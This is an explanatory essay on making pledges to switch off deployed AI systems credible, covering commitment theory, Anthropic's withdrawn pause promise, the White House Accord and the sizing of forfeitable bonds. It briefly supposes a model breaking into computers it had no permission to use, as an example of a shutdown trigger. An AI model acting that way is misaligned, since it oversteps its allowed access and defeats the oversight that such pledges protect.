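# Bonds, escrow and third-party triggers for making AI suspension pledges credible

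## What a suspension pledge is and why a bare promise is weak

A suspension pledge is a promise to stop running a deployed AI system, or a class of such systems, when stated conditions are met. The pledger may be the company that developed the system, a firm that operates it, or a state. The trigger is the event or finding that obliges the pledger to stop, such as a test showing that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or evidence that a model has broken into computers it had no permission to use. A pledger may also require that its rivals stop as well.

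The idea is appealing because a developer may learn how dangerous a system is only after people have begun to use it. But the pledge is hardest to keep when it falls due, so everyone else has reason to doubt well in advance that the developer will keep it. The AI company Anthropic had a prominent, closely related promise in place for more than two years before withdrawing it in February 2026.

### Halting, withholding and pausing training

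"Pausing AI" can mean several different things. A developer can halt a deployed system, which switches off something people are using today. It can withhold a finished model from the market. It can also pause training, which stops work on the next model while all existing ones keep running.

Halting a deployed system takes away revenue that the developer already has and strands customers who have built their work around the system. Withholding a model costs the developer only revenue it hoped to earn, and no outsider depends on the product yet. Pausing training may put a developer behind its competitors, though its customers might not notice for months. Outsiders can also check some of these acts far more easily than others. Anybody with an account can tell whether a publicly available system still responds, but a training run happens inside a data center, which looks much the same from the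 street whether or not the run is paused.

A developer can keep a model from customers and still use it for its own research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, requires the company's published risk reports to cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A pledge to switch a model off therefore has to specify whether the developer's own staff must stop using it. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot halt the copies on other people's machines.

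Most published proposals, and most of the promises below, concern training or release, so they are only indirect evidence about suspension pledges. My guess is that a company that finds it too costly to stop training unilaterally will find it even harder to switch off a product with paying customers.

### The day the pledge falls due

A developer whose model schedules hospital appointments, processes insurance claims and writes code for several thousand software firms might pledge to switch it off if an independent laboratory finds that it gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Assume the pledge is sincere. With invented numbers, being believed is worth 100 to the developer, because cautious customers sign up, regulators hold back, and a rival or two makes a matching promise. The developer puts the chance of the trigger at one in ten and expects stopping to cost 500 in refunds,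 lost contracts and customers who never return. The expected cost of 50 is less than the benefit of 100, so the promise is worth making.

Two years later the laboratory reports that finding, which had a one-in-ten chance of occurring. The developer has already received its 100. It can now stop and lose 500, or break its promise and lose whatever follows from bad press and mistrust. If that loss is 200, the developer does better by carrying on.

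Let *B* be the benefit of being believed, *p* the probability of the trigger, *C* the cost of stopping and *R* the cost of breaking the promise. A developer that means to keep its word gains from pledging when *B* > *pC*. If the trigger occurs, it gains from keeping its word only when *R* > *C*. Both *B* > *pC* and *C* > *R* can be true at once, so a developer can pledge honestly and later gain by breaking its word, without having changed its mind about anything. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it is sensible to make but too costly to carry out when the time comes.

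A regulator or rival can make the same comparison, and if it expects *C* to exceed *R*, it will give the pledge no weight. *B* then shrinks toward zero, and even a developer that fully intends to stop gains almost nothing by promising to. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because, when it falls due, keeping it will be in the pledger's interest or out of the pledger's control. A sincere pledger therefore has its own reason to want a binding pledge.

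Customers' reliance widens the gap. A hospital that has closed its old scheduling office cannot rebuild it over a weekend, so it will ask for an exception, with good reason. If the pledge also works as advertising, each customer it attracts makes it harder to honor. Meanwhile, most of the benefit of stopping goes to strangers who would otherwise have been harmed, and it never appears in the developer's accounts.

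Reputation does give a company a reason to keep its pledge, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this reason is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then took much more interest in the practice. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei is describing his own company, but the mechanism is plausible. The account does not establish whether *R* ever grows large enough to outweigh the loss of a main product.

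### How Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and the level of safeguards the company had to have in place for each. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outruns the safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause deployment as well as development. In both accounts, the promise was chiefly about making and releasing new models, and it did not depend on what anyone else did.

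Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. In the policy, Anthropic cites a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could make the world less safe. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

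In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons from two and a half years of running the policy. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards that higher levels would require looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes its top security standard as "currently not possible". The company considered defining the higher levels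 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

These reasons are serious, but they have different implications. If pausing alone really would make the world less safe, then a device that had forced Anthropic to keep its promise would have done harm, which is an argument for making pledges conditional on what rivals do. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a separate problem. A financial penalty does not make a vague test result clear, and a larger penalty gives the pledger more reason to dispute the result.

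Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had not yet arisen, and that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. The company thus changed its promise before the trigger was met, while changing it was still easy, because it foresaw that keeping it would become too hard. A pledge that its maker can rewrite may fail long before the trigger, so any device that backs the pledge has to guard against amendment as well as breach.

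Anthropic's safety policy was easy to amend. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to ignore him if he begged to be untied. Anthropic had nobody who was bound to refuse its changes. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes these governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. It must publish each new version by the date it takes effect and log the differences, but it needs no outsider's consent. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further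 revisions between April and July 2026.

Anthropic lost some trust over the withdrawal, but it forfeited no money and no legal right. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI developer's safety promises were worth anything. If they are right, other developers will now find it harder to be believed too.

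### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 kept some commitments to delay, all of which depend on where competitors stand. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is instead strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

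The case that people worry about most falls between those cases. It is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in it. Anthropic also decides for itself which case applies, and so whether its pledge is triggered. It warns that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgment.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and stated that it would expect to pause if other developers verifiably did the same. *C* is lower for a conditional offer like this than for a lone promise, because customers have nowhere else to go when every developer stops. But an expectation is weaker than an undertaking, and the offer depends mostly on verification. Someone has to verify that developers have stopped, and before it stops, each developer has to believe that the others will too. Anthropic has begun working with embedded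 evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who might in time provide some of that assurance, though only about Anthropic. Developers that agree to stop together may also face antitrust problems.

### The White House Accord

The broadest promise so far contains no pause at all. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI in general. Trump published the text on Truth Social, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

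- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

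The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

Unlike most of the promises discussed so far, the Accord clearly covers systems already in use. It also lets an outside auditor examine them, which a bare promise usually doesn't. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the resulting duty is to remedy the problem. None of the four layers requires a company to switch off a model, whatever the auditor finds. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

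The document also attaches no consequence to ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that he told journalists AI companies should police themselves. Trump adviser David Sacks defended this arrangement by arguing that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem anyway. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only once the damage is done. The advocates have the stronger argument when it comes to a suspension pledge, because the purpose of suspending a system is to act before the damage. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start".

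### Costly steps without an outside device

Developers sometimes accept delays that no contract or regulator requires. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would delay a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a new model, by at least six weeks. It also pledged, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research and development.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled how much both measures would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it delays the full automation of AI research by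 a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The six-week delay achieves so little presumably because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during it, whereas the waiting period applies to each new model and slows the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei proposes that legislation initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that such a rule would cause delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These estimates generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. All of the estimates are medians of wide distributions.

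The two steps are some evidence about pledges, because they show a developer giving up time that it could have used to compete. But Anthropic chose when to give up that time and how much, and a suspension pledge takes away that choice. Nobody has to trust Anthropic to begin a delay that is already under way, but the waiting period is a promise about future models, and Anthropic can end the experiment when it likes. Neither step interrupts a service that customers rely on.

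Amodei does not present them as a path to a full stop, and considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. Lifland disagrees about the pause. The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. Research and development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

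That dispute is about development, and people on either side of it can still want a particular deployed system switched off when it proves dangerous. Amodei's aside is still a good example of a bare promise. The trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe, and the company faces no consequences if it carries on regardless.

Three devices could make such promises more credible, either by penalizing a breach or by taking the decision away from the pledger. A forfeitable bond is money or other assets that the pledger sets aside and loses if it breaks the pledge. Escrowed authority gives an independent party the power to shut the system down, or the keys the system needs to run, and requires that party to act when agreed conditions are met. An automatic trigger is a contract term that takes effect when a defined event occurs, without a new decision by the pledger.

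## How a device changes the decision to break a pledge

Each of the three devices makes it either more expensive or impossible for a developer to break its pledge when the pledge falls due. Most of the theory behind them is older than the AI industry and comes from work on bargaining, hostages and war.

### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom of choice. One example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe a refusal to go higher, knowing that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But the buyer could make an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would then cost $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so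 the buyer would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

The bet works because it makes the buyer's claim true. But Schelling also saw that the seller could get around it by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party gets nothing. A forfeit only moves money between people, so they can agree to cancel it if they can all negotiate. Bets with many different people would make that harder.

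The buyer uses the bet against the seller, whereas a suspension pledge is closer to what Schelling called a promise, which people need whenever an agreement leaves one of them with a reason to cheat. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Without it, nobody would lend the corporation money or sign a contract with it, even though the right looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives. Similarly, a developer that cannot expose itself to any loss for breaking its pledge can offer a doubtful regulator only its word.

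Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished threats, which one party uses to gain an advantage over a rival, from commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship. Both tend to arise when someone makes a specialized, irreversible investment. For example, a supplier might have to buy machinery that can make parts for only one customer. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier will charge more to cover the risk, or refuse to buy the machinery. A customer who agrees to forfeit the cost of the machinery if they cancel can get a better price. Economists call this forfeit a hostage, after the people once held to secure treaties.

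With a suspension pledge, the exposed party may be a regulator that drops a planned licensing rule because it trusts the developer. The regulator may need years to bring the rule back.

### The condition for keeping a pledge

Let *G* be what a developer gains by breaking its pledge once the trigger has occurred, after subtracting the harm to its reputation. For the developer of the hospital scheduling model, stopping cost 500 and a broken promise cost 200, so *G* is 300. Let *F* be the loss that a device imposes for a breach, and *q* the chance that somebody detects the breach and collects the loss. A developer that cares only about its expected return will keep the pledge if

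*qF* ≥ *G*.

If *q* is one half, *F* has to be at least 600.

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, derives this condition for the simple case in which a pledger always loses its hostage after a breach. One player decides whether to post a hostage, a second player decides whether to trust the first, and the first then honors or abuses that trust. The first player honors it if the hostage is worth more to that player than the gain from cheating. The hostage's value to anyone else doesn't matter, so a bond would deter a breach just as well if the custodian burned the money. A forfeited hostage can also compensate the injured party, and Raub reports that in experiments compensation had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. Compensation would probably matter less to people who fear an engineered pathogen, since no payment would undo the harm.

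The probability *q* is easy to overestimate because it is the product of two chances. If outsiders notice a breach nine times in ten but a court then enforces the penalty only half the time, *q* is 0.45, and *F* must be more than twice *G*. Outsiders are less likely to notice a copy that the developer runs only for its own staff.

The wording of the trigger also matters. Schelling warned that if the limit that triggers a penalty isn't defined objectively, both sides will look for a way to avoid a consequence that neither wants. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterward whether a country had been rewarded or punished, and the announcement was not very credible. A pledge to suspend a model that poses "unacceptable risk"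 has the same defect if it doesn't define "unacceptable". Schelling's remedy was to tie the consequence to something visible, even if the choice is a little arbitrary. For an AI system, that might be a score on a named test or a confirmed intrusion into someone else's network.

### Four kinds of cost, and foreclosure

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that an adversary without such assurance might start a war to stop the United States from developing that AI first. They sort the costs that can back a promise into four kinds, based on when the pledger incurs them and whether keeping the promise changes their size. The examples below apply these four kinds to suspension.

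| Kind of cost | When the pledger pays | What keeping the pledge does | Suspension example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | After a breach | Avoids the cost | A developer names its trigger publicly, so that customers and regulators will punish it for carrying on |
| Sunk | At the start | Nothing | A developer takes its model offline for a week, before any trigger, to show that it will give up revenue |
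| Installment | Later | Nothing | A developer commits itself to paying for ten years of outside testing |
| Reducible | At the start | Recovers some or all of the cost | A developer deposits money and gets it back if it suspends when required |

Tying hands and reducible costs add to *F*. Sunk and installment costs do not, because the developer pays them whether or not it stops, so they can persuade outsiders only by revealing something about the developer.

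One action can carry several kinds of cost. Mobilizing troops costs a country money immediately, but it may also improve the country's chances if war comes. Similarly, a developer could pay to keep a basic backup scheduling system ready in every hospital it serves. It cannot get that money back, but if the backup cuts the cost of stopping from 500 to 400, *G* falls from 300 to 200. Spending on the ability to stop can therefore make a pledge more credible.

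Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising kinds because they do not rely on an audience that wants to punish a breach. American voters might not mind if their government broke a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit them. A developer's customers could be even more forgiving, since a hospital that depends on the model would be relieved that it was still running. The paper's speculative proposal for assets in escrow relies on a reducible cost, while its proposal for assets that lock or degrade automatically after a first strike is a way of tying hands.

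Patell and Guest treat foreclosure separately. It removes an option instead of penalizing it. Schelling's example is two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to make it useless to do so. A developer could foreclose by arranging for its model to run only with a key that an outsider holds. The developer then cannot obtain *G* while the lock holds, however large the temptation is.

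But a developer may be able to work around a lock. In the cases that Patell and Guest discuss, a rival would have to verify that every known AI system carries the agreed restrictions and that no secret systems exist. A restricted system might also help to build an unrestricted successor. Similarly, a developer that cannot run its main copy of a model may have another copy, or may train a replacement. The lock does not block those options, so the developer would still decide whether to use them by comparing gains with penalties.

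### Sincere and insincere pledgers

A regulator would like to know which developers mean what they promise. Patell and Guest's signaling model suggests that a device can make a pledge hold without answering that question. In the model, State A is about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI, and State B is afraid of what A will do with it. State A is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from using the advantage against B, or aggressive, in which case it gains *D*. State A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. Play then proceeds in three steps:

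1. A decides whether to accept a penalty *m*, which it will pay if it later uses its advantage against B.
2. B sees A's decision and either starts a preventive war, which costs each side *W*, or waits.
3. If B has waited, A gains its advantage and either exploits it or leaves B alone. Being exploited costs B more than a war would.

Suppose *D* is 80, *W* is 50 and *m* is 100, all invented numbers. In the last step even an aggressive A leaves B alone, because it would gain 80 by exploiting its advantage and lose 100 to the penalty. B foresees this, so it waits if A has accepted the penalty and attacks if A has refused. Both types of A therefore accept, which economists call a pooling equilibrium because the two types behave alike. B never learns which type it faces, but it is safe as long as *m* is at least *D*. This is the condition *qF* ≥ *G* with *q* equal to one, because in the model A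 always pays the penalty if it exploits its advantage.

Accepting the penalty would tell B more if only the restrained type did it, but the aggressive type generally would too. If B trusted every state that accepted, an aggressive state that accepted would at worst leave B alone and end with zero, which is better than losing 50 in a war. Patell and Guest find an exception for an aggressive state that is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight early.

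If the penalty is replaced with a payment that A makes at the start and never recovers, the money is gone whatever A does at the last step, so an aggressive state exploits its advantage and gains 80. The payment does not screen out aggressive states in advance either. A restrained state would pay up to 50 to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would pay up to 130, because it avoids the war and also gets a chance to gain the 80. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

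Software companies don't face preventive war, but the argument about sunk costs still applies to them. In the hospital example, being believed was worth 100 and a sincere developer expected to lose 50 from its promise, so it would spend up to 50 on being believed. An insincere developer, which plans to carry on, expects to lose only 20, a tenth of the damage to its reputation. It would spend up to 80, more than the sincere developer, because it gains more from being believed. The argument about penalties also applies, since a developer that never meant to stop will stop if *qF* exceeds *G*.

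Two of the model's assumptions fit developers badly. The first is that keeping a promise costs nothing. That holds for a restrained state, which therefore has no reason to refuse even an enormous penalty, but a sincere developer loses 500 by keeping its promise and might reasonably decline to make one. The second is that a breach is unmistakable. A developer can dispute whether the trigger occurred or quietly continue the suspended work internally, so *q* matters much more for developers.

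Some devices do reveal sincerity. In Raub's extended model, this can happen if a reliable pledger loses less by setting up the device than an unreliable one does. Raub gives the example of a new employee who buys a home near the job. Moving would weaken the bargaining position of an employee who expects offers from elsewhere, so the employer can treat the purchase as some evidence that the employee doesn't expect them. Perhaps a developer that opens its incident logs to an outside inspector sends a similar signal, since a developer with something to hide would lose much more by doing so.

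### When the gain or the leadership changes

The parties set *F* when they sign, but the developer compares it with *G* on the day of the trigger. Patell and Guest call the main danger of this delay the power shift problem. Powerful AI could increase the gain from breaking the pledge and also weaken the penalty. It could make a country so rich that a deposit that looks huge today would seem trivial, and so strong that it no longer needs other countries' good opinion.

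Developers face this problem too. Suppose two years of growth raise the cost of stopping from 500 to 1,500 while the reputational loss stays at 200. Then *G* rises from 300 to 1,300. A penalty of 600 with a one-in-two chance of collection still has an expected cost of only 300, less than a quarter of the gain. The trigger may make things worse, since the abilities that make a model dangerous can also make it valuable. A contract can keep up with ordinary growth by tying the penalty to revenue, which auditors can measure. Courts can usually collect from a company, though they could not collect from a state that dominated all the others. But if a model gave its developer that kind of power, the developer would be in much the same position as the state in Patell and Guest's paper, and a penalty tied to revenue would not be enough.

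The type shift problem is that the pledger may change. New leaders may take over, or the existing ones may change their minds, as Anthropic's did about its pause commitment. In the model, B now has to consider the chance *d* that a restrained state will turn aggressive before the last step. If B would lose *W* in a war and *L* if exploited, it waits only when *dL* ≤ *W*. With losses of 50 from war and 500 from exploitation, B will tolerate a chance of up to one in ten. A regulator can reason the same way, relying on a pledge instead of imposing a burdensome rule now if the risk that the pledger will change is small enough.

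Patell and Guest conclude from this that a shift in type can undermine a promise even when a penalty backs it. However, their calculation assumes that a state that turned aggressive would exploit its advantage. In their penalty model, a large enough *m* stops aggressive states too. The shift is therefore dangerous when the parties set the penalty to deter a less aggressive state, or when the new leaders want the prize more than anyone expected. A developer's bond should be large enough to restrain the least scrupulous owner who could plausibly take over, even if everyone trusts the present management. A sunk cost or a good record gives much less protection, because each is evidence about the current managers, who may leave.

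### Why a developer would accept a device

All of this assumes that a developer has agreed to the device, but usually nobody can make it agree. It will do so only if it expects to be better off, which economists call the participation condition. For a bare promise, the benefit *B* of being believed only had to exceed *pC*, the expected cost of stopping. With a device, it also has to cover the cost *K* of setting the device up, and the risk of losing the penalty by mistake. If *f* is the chance that a false trigger costs the developer *F* although it kept its word, the condition is

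*B* ≥ *pC* + *K* + *fF*.

The penalty must therefore be at least *G*/*q* to deter a breach and at most (*B* − *pC* − *K*)/*f* for the developer to accept it. In the hospital example, *B* − *pC* is 50, so even with no setup costs, the developer would accept a penalty of 600 only if the chance of losing it by mistake were below about 8 percent. With a less reliable trigger, any penalty large enough to deter a breach would be too large for the developer to accept. A more accurate trigger can therefore make larger bonds acceptable. Raub's model also has an upper limit on the hostage, but only if a pledger that behaves well can lose it.

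Much of *B* can come from reciprocity. A developer that would gain little from customers by binding itself might gain a great deal if its rivals bound themselves in return. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a related bargain in which AI firms commit to donating a large share of any extremely large profits. No firm wants to be the only one to sign, so the clause in their model takes effect only after every competitor has joined. Each firm then only has to decide whether it prefers everyone joining to no one joining.

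In the model, firms can get ahead by cutting safety, and a disaster wipes out everyone's payoff. Sharing the prize makes losing the race less painful, so the leading firm has less reason to take risks. Suppose firms consider losing to a rival 80 percent as bad as a disaster, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. If all firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, the safety level doubles to 0.5.

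Bova and colleagues find that firms have most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. These findings are encouraging for reciprocal pledges, but the model assumes that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The model explains why firms would join such a bargain better than why they would honor it. It also concerns the race to develop AI and does not directly address switching off a product in use.

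Suspending jointly costs each developer less than suspending alone, but it also makes cheating more profitable, because a developer that kept running could take all the others' customers. A joint pledge may therefore need a larger penalty than a lone one. The developers could also agree that if one resumes, the others may too, which limits the cheat's gain to what it can earn before the others notice and restart. But this protects the developers better than it protects the public, because it brings the suspended systems back into use.

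Schelling suggested building trust through small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, whoever goes second is tempted to keep the money. If they divide the gifts into many small installments, neither risks more than one installment. Developers could practice the same way, suspending one minor product for a day, then several for a week, while each checks that the others have done the same. They would have to practice before any trigger occurs, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous while its developer suspends it in steps.

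## Forfeitable bonds: how they would be set up and how large they must be

With a forfeitable bond, a custodian holds the penalty for a broken pledge in advance, so nobody has to recover money from a developer that may already have spent it. Patell and Guest propose a similar arrangement for the US government, which would transfer funds, other assets or computing resources to a third party and get them back only if it kept its commitments to other states. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept this today. A bond backing a company's pledge to switch off a deployed model would be more modest but raises many of the same problems.

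### From deposit to forfeit

Suppose a developer pledges to suspend a model for 12 weeks if an independent laboratory finds that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A bond could back the pledge as follows:

1. The developer transfers the bond to a custodian, such as a bank, under a contract that defines the trigger, the deadline for stopping and the beneficiary.
2. The laboratory reports that the model meets the trigger. The developer loses nothing yet.
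3. The developer has 72 hours to switch the model off, including any copies that its own staff use.
4. An auditor checks whether the model is still running. If it has stopped, the custodian simply goes on holding the bond.
5. If the model is still running, the auditor certifies a breach and the custodian pays the beneficiary.
6. If the developer never breaks the pledge, the custodian returns the bond when the pledge ends.

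The developer forfeits the bond for failing to stop, not for having a dangerous model. If the laboratory's report alone triggered forfeiture, the developer would have a strong reason to avoid the test and less reason to switch the model off afterward, since the money would already be gone.

If a developer forfeits the whole bond on the first day of a breach, the bond gives it no reason to stop running the model for the rest of the 12-week suspension. The contract could instead require the developer to forfeit one-twelfth of the bond for each week it runs the model. Even a developer that had cheated for a month would then have a reason to stop.

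### A worked example

*This is a hypothetical with invented numbers.* The developer would gain $12 billion by ignoring the pledge for the 12 weeks, after allowing for the harm to its reputation. The chance that somebody detects the breach is 0.8, and the chance that the custodian then collects the money for the beneficiary is 0.75. The developer's chance of losing the bond is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. To meet the condition *qF* ≥ *G*, the bond must be at least $12 billion ÷ 0.6 = $20 billion. With weekly forfeits, that is about $1.67 billion a week against a weekly gain of $1 billion.

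If the gain from breaking the pledge doubles to $24 billion and the bond stays the same, the developer's expected loss is still $12 billion, so breaking the pledge leaves it $12 billion ahead. The bond would have to double as well. The table also shows the effect of changing the probabilities. Its yearly cost assumes that tying up capital costs the developer 5 percent a year, before any interest the deposit earns.

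| Case | Gain from breach | Chance of losing the bond | Smallest sufficient bond | Yearly cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $12 billion | 0.60 | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Gain doubles | $24 billion | 0.60 | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| Detection falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | $12 billion | 0.30 | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| Collection rises from 0.75 to 0.95 | $12 billion | 0.76 | $15.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

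A detection probability of 0.8 may be too high for a copy that the developer runs in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and might miss smaller ones. A developer could probably run a suspended model for its own researchers on far fewer chips than that.

The $12 billion gain is realistic for a leading developer. At $1 billion a week, it equals $52 billion a year, close to OpenAI's total annualized revenue as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The gain from running one model would be smaller if customers could switch to the developer's other models, and larger if a suspension drove them away for good. Suspending a model might not save much money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic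 Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. It would presumably owe most of that whether or not a particular model was running.

A $20 billion bond would equal about 40 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue and 25 percent of Anthropic's. It would be twice OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its yearly cost of $1 billion looks much more manageable, at about 2 percent of annualized revenue for OpenAI and just over 1 percent for Anthropic.

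But finding the $20 billion could be hard. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds the company's current revenue. A developer in that position needs its cash for computing, so locking up $20 billion may cost it well over 5 percent. A 1 percent chance each year of wrongly losing the bond would also add $200 million to the expected annual cost.

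### What the developer could post

A developer can post a bond without handing over cash. The main alternatives differ in how much they cost before a breach and how easily the custodian can collect after one.

| Form | How it works | Cost before a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | A custodian holds cash or safe government debt | The return that the developer could have earned elsewhere | It ties up the full amount |
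| Surety bond | A surety company, often an insurer, promises to pay the beneficiary and then recovers the money from the developer | A yearly premium, and perhaps collateral | The surety may dispute the claim |
| Standby letter of credit | A bank promises to pay when it receives specified documents, and then recovers the money from the developer | A yearly fee, and perhaps collateral | The letter may expire |
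| Shares in trust | A trustee holds shares in the developer and gives them up after a breach | Little or no cash | The shares may lose value just when the beneficiary needs them |
| Chips abroad | The developer or its government runs AI chips in a country that can seize them | Extra security, and the risk of a wrongful seizure | The host may want the chips for itself |

The difference between a surety bond and a standby letter of credit matters most when the developer denies that it broke its pledge. A surety can usually raise the same defenses as the developer, so it may investigate for months and pay only after a lawsuit. A bank that issues a letter of credit looks only at the documents. If the auditor's certificate meets the terms of the letter, the bank has to pay, except in narrow cases such as fraud, and the developer can dispute the payment afterward. If using a letter of credit raised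 the chance of collection from 0.75 to 0.95, the developer could post $4.2 billion less. But a mistaken or dishonest certificate would do more damage, because so much would depend on it.

Letters of credit often run for a year at a time, so a developer could wait for its letter to lapse. To prevent this, the contract could let the custodian draw the full amount if the bank refuses to renew, and hold it as cash. A penalty paid by a bank or surety also doesn't deter a developer that is about to go bankrupt, because the developer will never repay them. Banks and sureties are likely to anticipate this and demand collateral from a financially weak developer, which makes the arrangement cost about as much as cash in escrow.

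Shares would suit a developer whose value far exceeds its cash. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic is aiming for $1.4 trillion when it goes public. A $20 billion bond would be about 1.6 percent of OpenAI's valuation and 1.4 percent of Anthropic's target. The developer could issue new shares to a trustee, who would not vote them and would give them up only after a breach.

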